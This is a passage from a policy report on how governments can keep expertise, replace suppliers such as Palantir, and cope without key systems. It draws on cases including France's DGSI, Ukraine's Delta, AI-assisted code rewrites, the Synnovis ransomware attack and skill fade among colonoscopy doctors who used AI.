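| Writing requirements | Say what officials need to know, in terms any company could bid to meet | The agency asks for what the supplier already sells |
| Owning the architecture and data model | Decide how the parts connect and what each category means | Each new part fits only the supplier's platform |
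| Testing | Choose the cases, run them and count the errors | The supplier picks cases its system handles well |
| Reading logs | Find out who saw a record and which version gave an answer | Nobody notices misuse or a bad update |
| Negotiating | Estimate a fair price and the cost of leaving | The agency cannot tell a good offer from a bad one |
| Running an exit | List what the system does and move one function as a trial | Ministers hear that leaving is impossible and cannot check |

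Agencies often rush the requirements. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, says in *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works* that teams under pressure to deliver may award a digital contract before they fully understand what they need from it. They then have to change the contract when the supplier has no competitors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that in 2023 public bodies paid the companies that run technology for them over 50% more than the contract value, and it names changes of scope as one of the reasons. A buyer can also specify too much, and the watchdog warns that some contracts leave suppliers little room to use their own expertise.

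Owning the data model means making decisions that only look technical. Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a patient waiting only for medicines counts as ready to go home. If so, the hospital's list of discharge delays immediately gets longer. Doctors and managers should make that choice, and they need a colleague who can find the rule in the software and explain it.

The right to audit supplier staff's access to NHS records protects patients only if somebody outside the supplier checks the access logs and knows what normal access looks like.

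Poor negotiating also costs money. The review found that 12 British government departments bought Google products through seven resellers and together missed volume discounts of 10%. The government also had no common agreement with the software company VMware, so it was exposed when prices rose after a takeover.

An agency can hire outsiders for some of this work, such as having independent auditors run a yearly test. But outsiders may have interests of their own. Accenture and PwC, for example, advise many governments but also belong to the consortium that supplies the NHS platform. The agency's own staff must decide what to ask outsiders and whether to believe their answers.

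### Do better buyers get better results?

It is hard to tell whether skilled staff improve contracts, because a skilled office may have easier ones. In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem by studying deaths among certain kinds of employee in US federal offices. A death reduces an office's competence but should be unrelated to how difficult its contracts are. They found that greater competence reduced delays, cost overruns and renegotiations, and that cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of this effect. However, a death also distresses the remaining staff, which could slow an office down for a while even if it lost no vital skill.

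The size of the effect is clearest in road building. *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025) linked about 1,700 California highway projects to the state engineers in charge of them. It measured an engineer's quality by the part of their pay that job title and year could not explain. Because California pays its engineers on a rigid scale, the paper took this as a sign of experience and performance.

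Projects cost 14% less per mile when their head was at the 75th percentile of quality rather than the 25th, a saving of $384,000 for the median project. The engineer who supervised construction made no difference to total cost on average, and seemed to help only when the project head was also good. One likely reason is that the plans and the contract settle most of the cost before building starts.

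Losing experienced engineers was expensive. When an extra 1% of a district's engineers retired, or about six people in an average district, its new projects cost 4.3% more on average and took about 12 days longer. The median project's cost rose less, and that rise could be due to chance, so a few expensive projects may account for much of the increase in the average.

Pay is an imperfect measure of quality, and managers may give their best engineers particular kinds of project. Liscow and colleagues say the best engineers tend to get the harder ones, which would make the true effect larger than estimated. In an earlier comparison of all 50 states, *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2023), Liscow, Nober and Slattery similarly found that highway departments with one standard deviation more staff capacity had 16% lower costs, though they stress that this is a correlation.

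The direction of these results probably carries over to software better than their size, because resurfacing a road is a poor model for software in some respects. Software projects are harder to compare than miles of road, since no two police forces want quite the same system. Much of a software contract may also be licence fees, which careful planning does little to reduce. But the quality of California's engineers mattered most where few companies competed, and an agency tied to one supplier has very little competition to protect it. The federal study also covers services, which are more like software than roads are.

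Suppose an agency spends £25 million a year on a sensemaking system and employs five experts to manage it, at £100,000 each. The experts would cost £500,000 a year, or 2% of the contract, so a seventh of the saving found in California would cover their cost.

### Britain's missing specialists

The British public sector spent about £26 billion on digital technology and data in 2023. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, around £5 billion of this went on permanent staff and £14.5 billion on contractors, consultants and companies that run systems. The average contractor cost £182,000 a year and the average permanent employee £61,000. Managers still hired contractors, partly because limits on staff numbers made it easier to get approval for a contractor than for a permanent employee.

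Only 28% of the more than 500 leaders the review consulted, across 120 public bodies, thought their organisation had enough skill to monitor suppliers and improve their performance. About half of the civil service's recruitment campaigns for digital and data staff failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019. NHS England, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, which all buy large data systems, had no digital leader on their executive committees.

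The central teams were also small. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) counted 15 people managing relations with the government's largest digital suppliers. They belonged to a commercial profession of about 6,000, according to Civil Service World's *MPs ‘must wait’ for answers to concerns about departments’ tech procurement*. Individual departments also have contract managers who deal with such companies.

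The government wants one civil servant in ten to have a digital job by 2030. Mian (2026), the senior official at the technology department, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the share was about 5% in July 2026. Other official figures for 2025 put it at 5.5% or 6%. The definitions may differ, but there is no sign of growth. Mian also wrote that the government had no clear forecast of how many AI specialists it would need. A workforce strategy planned for June had not yet appeared.

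The government is far from its target of 10% of civil servants in digital roles. Civil Service World's *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs* reported about 30,000 digital staff in 2025, roughly 6% of the civil service. Reaching 10% would take some 20,000 more if the civil service stayed the same size. The government plans to replace 7,000 contractors and consultants with civil servants, and wants 2,000 apprentices by 2030. That leaves about 11,000 people to find by other means, and half the recruitment campaigns had been failing.

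Replacing the contractors could save up to £500 million a year, or about £71,000 for each post. A contractor costs £121,000 more than an employee on average, so the plan may leave some room for better pay.

### What the United States closed and reopened

The US government dismantled much of its central expertise in early 2025. On his first day in office, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and gave it a leading part in his campaign to cut costs. Its technologists had helped agencies fix failing systems. In February, 21 of its staff resigned together in protest. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team it called non-critical, which had built software for agencies and helped them buy it.

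By December 2025 the government was recruiting again, with the Office of Personnel Management announcing the US Tech Force, which aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. The program brings in people with recent skills, but the California retirements suggest that beginners will not quickly replace experienced staff. Someone who spends six months learning how an agency's data work also has only 18 months left to use that knowledge.

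### When councils build their own tools

British councils have fewer specialists than central government. Digital and data jobs make up 2% of their workforce, half the benchmark in the government's review. Councils also often have few suppliers to choose from. For children's social care software, they buy from three main companies and keep a system for a median of ten years.

Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar groups about responsible AI in local services. The interviews, held between June and August 2025, used special educational needs as the main example. One person described councils as "at the mercy of vendors", because there was no guarantee that suppliers would act on councils' feedback promptly. Another said that the few specialist companies wanted to add their own AI to their products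 and charge councils for it.

Some councils had begun to build tools for particular children's needs. Interviewees generally thought these suited local needs better than a large company's standard product. The study cannot show how common or how good these tools are, because it did not test them or compare their costs, and it recruited some participants through other participants.

Interviewees also recognised that many councils lack the staff to do this. One said that councils working with universities were moving faster, although more capable councils may also be more likely to find partners. A small council that builds a tool with one programmer could come to depend on that programmer as heavily as it used to depend on a company. Councils would reduce this risk by sharing a tool and each keeping staff who understand it.

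### The skill to build and the skill to judge

Governments usually cannot match what AI companies pay their best engineers, which is a serious objection to building advanced models in-house but a much weaker one to keeping the six jobs. Training software to find tanks in satellite images takes rare skills and a great deal of computing power, while checking whether it misses tanks under trees takes people who can design a fair test and know how armies hide tanks. Chicago's auditors needed only the city's own dispatch records to question the value of ShotSpotter.

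Some of the best judges of an AI system's output have no technical job. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. She read the summary and saw that it had picked out "something completely different". If she had not read it, the person assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

To judge suppliers, a government still needs some staff who have built software themselves. A manager who has never done so may not realise that a supplier's six-month estimate covers three weeks of work. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the British government's AI incubator, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the people in charge of technical delivery are often civil servants who previously ran something else. She thought the standard of expertise was far below that of industry.

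Hiring people who can judge AI systems is not cheap either. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared civil service pay with private pay for several roles. The last column roughly describes how each role helps an agency that buys its software.

| Role | Shortfall in civil service pay | Main use to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Technical architect | £30,000 (36%) | Owning the architecture |
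| Business analyst | £24,000 (37%) | Writing requirements |
| Cyber specialist | £23,000 (35%) | Reading logs |
| Test engineer | £15,000 (27%) | Testing |
| DevOps engineer | £25,000 (35%) | Releasing and running software |
| Software developer | £5,000 (10%) | Writing code |
| Infrastructure engineer | £5,000 (9%) | Maintaining servers and networks |

Apart from DevOps, government pay lags private pay most in the roles that help an agency judge what to buy, and less for people who write code. Closing the gaps for one architect, one analyst, one cyber specialist and one tester would cost £92,000 a year in total, about half the price of an average contractor.

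### Where to put the experts, and how to keep them

A central team can see what every department pays and negotiate for all of them at once. It can also afford a specialist whom a small agency would need for only a few weeks a year. But it will not know which hospital sends its records late, or what detectives mean by a "link" between two people. Decarolis and colleagues' finding about cooperation within an office is some reason to keep experts beside the people who use the system.

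The jobs therefore divide fairly naturally between a central team and the agencies. The central team could negotiate with the largest suppliers, keep price records and lend out experts for testing and exits. Each agency would write its own requirements, control its data model and read its logs. Britain has begun to divide the work similarly. Its central commercial staff lead relations with the biggest suppliers, and each department manages the companies that serve only that department, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026).

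More than 5,000 commercial staff have also completed some digital training, but that figure does not show whether they can now challenge a supplier's price. The Public Accounts Committee wrote in its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) that it was still unclear how the government would make sure each department had the skills it needed.

Central experts also need to be involved early. The London mayor's policing office examined the Metropolitan Police's contract too late to do much more than accept or refuse it. If software projects also depend more on project heads than on construction supervisors, an expert who helps write the requirements will do more good than one who reviews the finished contract.

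Higher pay is the simplest way to keep such people. Liscow and colleagues estimate that a project head one standard deviation better than average lowers costs by $475,000 to $749,000 a year. The average project head earns $154,000 in salary and benefits, while senior engineers in private companies earn $210,000 to $380,000. On those figures, California would save money by matching private pay to keep its best people. But other public employees may resent a colleague who earns far more at the same grade, and raising pay for everyone with a digital job title would waste much of the money. Britain uses a special pay scale for the most critical digital roles, which departments fund by spending less on outside providers, according to the Government Digital Service's *Digital, data and AI specialists*.

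An agency can also train its own experts. Britain's driver and vehicle licensing agency, the DVLA, began moving its technology work in-house in 2015. All its junior software and cloud engineers now come through its own training programmes. Training engineers this way takes years, and a budget cut can easily stop it, but they know the agency's systems from the start.

Secondments work much faster. The Ministry of Justice has used fellowships with leading AI companies to bring in specialists. Gilbert favoured "tours of duty", in which people spend a few years in government, as long as the salary does not make them "feel stupid for taking the job". Somebody who left an AI company last month will know better than most career officials what current models can do. Secondees suit work such as designing a test or training permanent staff. They are less suited to owning a data model, because they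 will leave, and they should not write requirements for a contract that their employer may want.

Companies including Palantir have agreed to consider members of the US Tech Force for employment after their two-year terms. This makes the scheme more attractive to applicants, but it also gives members who test a supplier's product a reason to be lenient if they hope to work there.

Banning former officials from working for suppliers would drive away many good candidates, since most employers of AI specialists sell to governments or hope to. A narrower rule would deter fewer of them. Former officials could join a supplier, but for two years after leaving government they could not work on any contract they had tested, negotiated or managed, or help the company bid for a new one with the same agency. The government could also put this rule in the supplier's contract, so that the company would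 be in breach if it assigned them to that work.

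## Can a government replace its supplier?

Good experts can tell an agency whether a replacement works, but someone has to build it first. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, adopted Palantir's software in 2016 as a stopgap. The agency was still using it ten years later, although France had by then chosen a French company to replace Palantir. Other European governments also want alternatives, but in late 2026 most had only plans for them.

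### Four routes away from a supplier

| Route | What it replaces | What the agency still depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic supplier | The foreign company | One company, now under the country's own laws | The DGSI's move to ChapsVision |
| Several suppliers behind common standards | The all-in-one platform | The standard, and whoever joins the parts together | Arcadia, a planned French military platform |
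| Open-source parts | Code that only the supplier may change | Engineers who understand the code | ICE's plan to store its data with open-source tools |
| A system the government builds | The company and its licence | The government's own team, and often rented servers and networks | Ukraine's Delta |

Choosing a domestic supplier changes which country's courts and politicians can pressure the company, but it does not make the company easier to replace.

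Common standards make single parts easier to replace. If five parts connect directly to one another, they may need ten connections, and replacing one part can mean rebuilding four of them. If all five follow one standard, each part needs only its connection to the standard. But when the system shows a wrong answer, somebody has to work out which part is at fault, and the company that does this may become the hardest to replace.

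A company cannot take back open-source code it has already released, because anyone may run and change it, but an agency using that code still needs people to maintain it. Agencies can also combine open-source and proprietary software, as ICE is doing by putting Palantir's applications on top of open-source storage.

### The DGSI's ten-year stopgap

In May 2016, six months after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, the DGSI's head, Patrick Calvar, told a parliamentary committee that France was clearly the country most under threat. The service had 261 case files covering more than 1,000 people and had blocked 15 terrorist plots since August 2013, according to the record of the hearing, Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Patrick Calvar, directeur général de la sécurité intérieure* (2016). According to Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026), the attacks of 2015 had shown that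 French services struggled to share and connect information held in several systems.

Calvar said that year that the DGSI needed software for this immediately and that no French company could provide it, according to Intel Today's *Two Years Ago* (2018). At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale in 2021, a speaker said France had chosen Palantir because it was effective, a simpler reason that is compatible with Calvar's.

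Software could not have solved every problem Calvar described. He told the committee about the man who attacked a Thalys train in 2015. Spain warned France about him, but the DGSI could not find him. A year later Germany reported that he was about to fly to Istanbul, and Spain then said he had moved to Belgium. France told the Belgians and stopped following him because he was not in France. The services had passed on what they knew, so a better search of the DGSI's own records would probably not have helped.

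Officials always called the arrangement with Palantir temporary, according to Euronews' *French security service to replace Palantir with domestic firm* (2026), but they renewed it in 2019, 2022 and 2025. Laurent Nuñez, who then ran the DGSI, said in 2018 that he wanted a French or European replacement, but the call for tenders came only in 2021. It was called OTDH, from the French for "tool for processing heterogeneous data".

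The DGSI used an innovation partnership, a procedure that lets a public body pay to develop something nobody sells yet and then buy the result. Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS* puts the programme's cost at about €40 million. Nine companies applied and three remained in 2023: ChapsVision, Blueway and Athea (a joint venture of Atos and Thales). Athea later dropped out, reportedly because it had missed its targets. NATO is testing products from Athea and two other companies for air command, so a supplier that fails in one competition may still be a useful rival in another.

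ChapsVision (2026) says it won the first part of the contract at the end of 2024 and the second in June 2026. The competition took about five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* that no French candidate had an operational product in late 2025. The DGSI signed with Palantir for another three years that December.

### What the move to ChapsVision covers

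Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced the choice on 16 June 2026. Days earlier, Washington had restricted foreigners' access to Fable, an Anthropic AI model. Lecornu cited this as proof that France could not rely on its partners' goodwill, according to SOFX's *France Cuts DGSI's Palantir Contract Six Months After Renewal, Selects ChapsVision*.

Despite the headlines, France still had its contract with Palantir. Palantir replied that the contract "remains fully in force", and Lecornu's office then explained that the DGSI would keep Palantir's tools until it could integrate ChapsVision's, "to avoid a capability gap" (Landauro, Reuters, *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*).

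Estimates of how long the move will take differ widely. Landauro wrote that it would probably take several years, while SOFX gives one to three. In September a French security source told the news agency AFP that ChapsVision was still completing the tool. According to Kitson's version of the AFP report (*Palantir chief says France's digital sovereignty push 'backfiring'*, 2026), deployment would take several months or more. Palantir's contract runs until 2028, as the MP Aurélien Saintoul notes in a written question to the interior minister (*Renouvellement du contrat de la DGSI à Palantir*). A move that takes one year from June 2026 would finish well before the contract ends, but one that takes three would finish in mid-2029, after it expires.

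Under the first part of the contract, ChapsVision's platform, Argonos, takes in phone calls, satellite images, live video, emails and the contents of seized phones, then cleans the data and removes duplicates. Under the second part, it turns the results into a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and events with the links between them. For example, if two suspects have never spoken to each other but have both called the same garage, the graph would show a connection that an analyst might miss when looking at either suspect's phone records alone.

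Together the two parts cover the integration layer, the ontology and the applications. France had split the work into parts that different companies could win, but ChapsVision won both. Le Grand Continent reports that all French ministries should have access to the platform from 2028. The French state could then depend on ChapsVision much more broadly than it did on Palantir.

The authorities did not say in June how they would manage the transition or what it would eventually cost. A large part of the work may be moving ten years of analysts' links and notes out of Palantir's software. The New York police and Palantir had a dispute over the same problem in 2017. Palantir (2025) says its renewed contract covers integration, support and assistance as well as the software. Those services could help if the DGSI can use them to get its analysis out.

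The new supplier, ChapsVision, brings its own risks. It was founded in 2019 and has grown by buying more than 25 companies, so Argonos combines technology from several of them. It has nearly 1,100 employees and revenue of about €200 million, roughly a twentieth of Palantir's. The company calls itself profitable, but trouble in its business of intercepting communications for the courts badly hurt its 2025 results, according to Intelligence Online's *Plombé par la plateforme des interceptions judiciaires, ChapsVision mise sur Argonos* (2026). Its shareholders are all European, but they could sell. France would be safer with a contract that let it keep running and changing the code if the company failed or a foreign buyer took it over.

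A small supplier also has more reason to listen to a government customer. The €40 million programme is worth about a fifth of ChapsVision's yearly revenue, and being chosen by the French state is its best advertisement.

### Announced, contracted or working

| Buyer | Planned or actual system | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's armed forces | Delta | Working, alongside Palantir's software |
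| Germany's domestic intelligence service | ChapsVision's Argonos | Contracted and technically tested; full use needs a new law |
| DGSI | ChapsVision's Argonos | Contracted; Palantir still in use |
| French armed forces | Arcadia, from several suppliers | Announced; field version due by mid-2027 |
| German armed forces | A shortlist without Palantir | Announced; deployment due from 2027 |
| Dutch armed forces | A mix of Dutch and other European products | Announced; due within two years |

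Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, chose ChapsVision over Palantir in May 2026. According to Theatrum Belli's *Berlin se détourne de Palantir*, technical tests had succeeded and the service considered ChapsVision's tool ready for work against terrorism and espionage. A German company, Rola Security Solutions, is helping to install it. The BfV cannot use all the tool's analysis functions until parliament reforms the law on the intelligence services.

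Argonos was ready for the BfV in May but unfinished for the DGSI in September, perhaps because the two services want different things. Another likely reason is that the DGSI needs a product that can do everything its analysts now do in Palantir's, while a service without Palantir can start with whatever works. If so, the BfV's choice is better evidence that Argonos is a good product than that a Palantir customer can easily move to it.

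Armies are further behind. Some government and military officials told Reuters in November that Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale and operational experience (*European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, The Jerusalem Post). *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July President Emmanuel Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed a declaration promising a European "sovereign digital backbone" for defence, with Arcadia as its starting point. Arcadia does not exist yet, and France plans to award at least some of the contracts for it by the end of 2026.

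France's Arcadia platform is meant to have several suppliers. But Thales, the French defence group, built a contender in five months and plans to bid for every layer, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026). If it won them all, Arcadia would have only one supplier. The defence ministry could prevent this by limiting how many layers one company may win, though it would sometimes have to turn down the best bid.

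The German armed forces have a more modest aim. A person familiar with their shortlist told Reuters that none of the candidates would match Palantir, but that they would be good enough and should meet about 80% of the military's needs within a year. Those needs may not include everything Palantir offers. One possible supplier is the German company Helsing, which unveiled its Clarity software in November. It offered to deliver an early version to the German brigade in Lithuania within months, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

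The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years. Its arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, said Europe's knowledge is plentiful but "very fragmented". He expects to need a combination of suppliers, so the Dutch will need good standards or a capable company to join the products together.

Before the Swiss army had any Palantir software to replace, its staff warned in an internal assessment that American authorities might gain access to data held in the software, and that the army would depend on the company's specialists. They recommended looking at alternatives. The magazine Republik made the assessment public in December 2025. Avoiding a purchase is much cheaper than reversing one, but it leaves the army without the software's capabilities.

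### When a government builds its own

Ukraine's Delta is the best-known success. It shows commanders a shared map of the battlefield, built from reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people. Volunteers from Aerorozvidka, a drone reconnaissance group, began the work after Russia's first attack in 2014, and the defence ministry later took it over. The government formally approved it for use across the armed forces in February 2023, after soldiers had relied on it in battle.

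The US Army's Distributed Common Ground System, or DCGS-A, had a similar purpose and a far larger budget. It was supposed to bring the army's intelligence together in one place. The army directed the project, and contractors built it at a cost of billions of dollars. Soldiers in Afghanistan complained that it was slow and hard to use, and some units asked for Palantir's software instead.

When the army set out in 2016 to pay for a new version to be developed, Palantir sued, arguing that the army had ignored a federal law that favours commercial products where they can do the job. That October, in *Palantir USG v. United States*, Judge Marian Blank Horn agreed that the army had not properly examined whether a commercial product would meet its needs. She did not order the army to buy from Palantir, but it chose the company in 2019 after a competition with Raytheon.

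| | Delta | DCGS-A |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the work | Volunteers, then the defence ministry | The army's procurement staff, with large contractors |
| How it began | As a small tool that soldiers tried out | As a large programme with requirements set in advance |
| Who noticed faults | Users in close contact with the developers | Users far from the developers |
| Result | Forces adopted it widely | The army bought a commercial product |

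The most plausible lesson is that it helps when users are close to the people who can fix their software. A drone operator who found a fault in Delta could tell somebody able to fix it, while a soldier in Afghanistan had to go through a large programme office. But two cases can't prove this, since Ukraine was also fighting for its survival and volunteer projects that failed get little attention.

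Ukraine built Delta but still depends on foreign companies. It has also widely used Palantir's Maven, according to Reuters, and many of its units connect through Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX. Even a government that owns all its software can lose access to the information it provides when the connection fails. In November 2026, Ukraine reported serious disruptions to its Starlink access along the entire front line.

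DCGS-A also shows a risk of keeping work in-house. Officials who have spent years on their own system may be as reluctant to consider a rival as a customer locked in to a company. Horn's ruling addressed this by requiring the army to look at what was on sale before it paid for more development.

### What AI coding makes cheaper

A government deciding today whether to build its own system would face very different costs from those the DGSI faced in 2016. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. GitHub rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent, which came to more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex,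 the engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

In both cases, the owners had the original program, so they could give the old and new versions the same input and check whether the results matched. This is ideal work for an AI agent because the comparison lets it find and fix its own mistakes. An agency leaving Palantir would not have the source code, but it could compare the old and new systems' answers on the same records. Matching answers could still be wrong, since the new system might copy the old one's errors.

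Writing the code is also only part of the cost. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a common rule of thumb that 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after the initial development. If the €40 million for OTDH covers only development, the rule implies a lifetime cost of €100 million to €200 million. AI that cut development costs by three quarters would save €30 million, or 15% to 30% of the total.

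Klotz concludes that AI strengthens the case for building simple tools and custom applications, but that organisations will mostly keep buying the systems they cannot operate without. His paper analyses existing research and contains no new measurements, and the rule of thumb comes from works published between 1980 and 2002. AI agents can also find and repair faults in running software, so maintenance may get cheaper too. His stronger argument is that suppliers have the same AI tools. Palantir can use them to add features as fast as its rivals catch up.

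The ministry in the earlier example would have to spend £60 million to leave its supplier, and its case shows how much difference cheap code could make. The figures are again invented.

| Cost of leaving | Before AI coding | With AI coding | Why it falls or stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and applications | £25m | £5m | Agents write the code and compare it with the old system's answers |
| Data links | £10m | £8m | Agents write the connections, but each data owner must agree and explain its records |
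| Accreditation | £10m | £10m | Security officials have to examine the new system |
| Retraining and running both systems | £15m | £15m | Staff need time to learn the new system and trust it |
| **Total** | **£60m** | **£38m** | |

Making the code 80% cheaper would cut the cost of leaving by only 37%. Over seven years, the current supplier could then charge up to about £5.4 million a year more than a rival, down from about £8.6 million.

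Data links stay expensive because much of the work is finding out what the data means. An AI agent may write a connection to a hospital's database in an hour, but somebody at the hospital still has to grant access and explain why 400 patients have a discharge date in 1900. Accreditation may even take longer if agents produce hundreds of thousands of lines of code that no person has read. AI could help officials check the code, but they would first have to decide how far to trust the AI.

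Staff need time to trust a new system because they have to see when it is right and when it is wrong. Pentagon staff had to relearn which answers to check after they lost access to Claude, even though only the model had changed. A detective who has used one system for ten years will want to run important searches on both the old and new systems for a while.

Building software cheaply with AI may also create a new dependence. Klotz describes building with AI as a hybrid, in which the organisation owns the code but relies on an outside company's model to write it. If nobody on the staff understands the program, the agency will need such a model for every repair. This dependence is easier to escape than dependence on a platform, because another company's model can read the same code.

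### Does leaving cost capability?

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says that European governments are making themselves weaker. He told AFP in September that France's restrictions were "backfiring", and that people without technical expertise were deciding which software counted as sovereign. *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that in November he accused those in charge of Europe's innovation policy of lacking either competence or the will to make hard decisions. Karp said his warning about France had no commercial motive because Palantir has a very small business there, but he could lose much larger contracts across Europe.

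Good evidence supports part of his argument. NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, said he had yet to find another product that could combine such varied data so flexibly. The person who described Germany's shortlist accepted that none of the candidates would match Palantir, and the DGSI kept Palantir's tools because it feared a gap. With DCGS-A, soldiers had to use a worse tool for years while the army developed its own.

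But these cases mostly show what a government loses by leaving before a replacement is ready. The DGSI is avoiding that loss by running the old system until the new one works, although this will take money and time. New York's police also built a successor before cancelling their contract. The BfV gave up nothing it already had, and Delta shows that a government can build a system that soldiers choose to use in a major war. The claim about expertise also fits France poorly, because the DGSI ran a competition in several phases over about five years before it chose ChapsVision.

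Karp is right to call it sovereignty in name only when a government hires a European company to run closed American or Chinese AI models. A French platform that relied on such a model could lose access to it overnight, which is what Lecornu said he wanted to avoid.

The harder question is how much capability a government should give up for more control. Suppose Palantir's software scores 100 for usefulness, a European product scores 80, and having neither scores zero. On average, the European product would be better only if the chance of losing access to Palantir in a given year were above 20%, which seems far higher than the real risk for an ally of the United States. But losing a system during a war may be much worse than never having it. If losing Palantir scored minus 300, the European product would be better at any chance above 5%. If the European product also improved to 95, that threshold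 would fall to just over 1%.

These scores are invented. No government has published real ones, or a test of Palantir's software against a European product on the same data. Germany could start by saying which tasks make up the missing 20%. An army can probably accept a slower way to plan fuel deliveries, but not a system that fails to warn it of an attack.

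## Can an agency work without the system?

Replacements take time to build, and an agency may lose its system before one is ready. It may also decide that it doesn't need the system. After a sudden loss, staff have to continue the same work immediately by simpler means. An agency that decides to stop using its system can choose the date, and may accept that some of the work will no longer be done.

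### Ten weeks without a laboratory system

On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests and other laboratory work for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays. Synnovis supplies test results, not a picture of the whole hospital, but doctors rely on them for many decisions.

Urgent and emergency services stayed open at King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', the two trusts that suffered most from the cyber attack. If doctors did not know a patient's blood type, they could use type O, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Thousands of hospital appointments and procedures postponed after cyber attack* (2024). This kept transfusions going but used up scarce blood, so the health service appealed for donors. In the second week, the trusts postponed 111 cancer treatments and diverted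 46 organs to other trusts, according to Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024).

| Week after the attack | Outpatient appointments postponed | Planned procedures postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (10–16 June) | 1,294 | 320 |
| 3 (17–23 June) | 1,300 | 205 |
| 4 (24–30 June) | 1,517 | 136 |
| 11 (12–18 August) | 29 | 3 |
| 16 (16–22 September) | 6 | 5 |

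A month after the attack, the laboratories were working at 54% of their earlier capacity. Postponed procedures had fallen by more than half since the second week, while postponed appointments had risen. The hospitals may have prioritized surgical patients for the available tests, or they may have booked fewer operations.

Family doctors got urgent tests through mutual aid agreements, but NHS England did not report real progress with these until late June. Agreements signed before the attack might have saved weeks. Mutual aid also requires neighbours whose own systems still work. If a fault stopped a platform that most of a country's hospitals ran on, those hospitals could not help one another.

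Synnovis rebuilt its core systems, and testing for family doctors in three boroughs returned to the company on 15 August, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England London gives update on cyber attack*. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) records that the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures by late September. In 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

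### What a fallback needs

If a hospital's bed system fails, staff first need a recent copy of its data, stored where the same failure can't affect it. If the hospital discharges 120 patients a day at an even rate, a list printed a day before the failure will be wrong about 120 beds, but one printed four hours before will be wrong about only 20 or so, which nurses can correct by walking round the wards.

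They also need written instructions for who telephones which ward, what to write down, and who enters the paper records once the system is working again. Staff can easily forget that last step, and then a patient who changed beds at noon may still be listed in the old one that evening.

Instructions are of little use if nobody has tried them. The operating theatre team at Hillingdon could go back to updating its lists by hand one day a month. At two to three hours each time, this would take 24 to 36 hours a year, and the team would find out which telephone numbers no longer work.

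Finally, managers need a ranked list of functions, because the simpler method will be slower. When a laboratory can do only 54% of its usual work, somebody has to decide whose blood to test first, and doctors can make that decision better before an outage than on its first day.

### How skills fade

Some Pentagon staff went back to Excel for certain jobs when they lost Claude, which they could do because they had used Excel until recently. Going back gets harder every year. If 15% of a team leaves annually, 44% of the people who knew the old method will remain after five years, and 20% after ten. Those who stay get out of practice, because they have less reason to look carefully when software does it for them.

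The best evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

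That is a fall of about a fifth, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, so some other change between the two periods may have caused the fall. For example, if doctors began to use AI on the patients most likely to have growths, they would have found fewer in everyone else. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences of this kind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss and treats this one as an early signal.

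AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six doctors and reported better results from those who had trained with AI, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

The Polish result probably applies best to work that also depends on a trained eye, such as an analyst's search for vehicles in satellite images that Maven has already marked. It is less relevant to telephoning wards to ask about free beds, which a new employee could learn in a day. An agency could measure any loss of skill among its staff by giving them a few hundred unmarked images every year and comparing their scores from year to year.

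### Chicago turns off ShotSpotter

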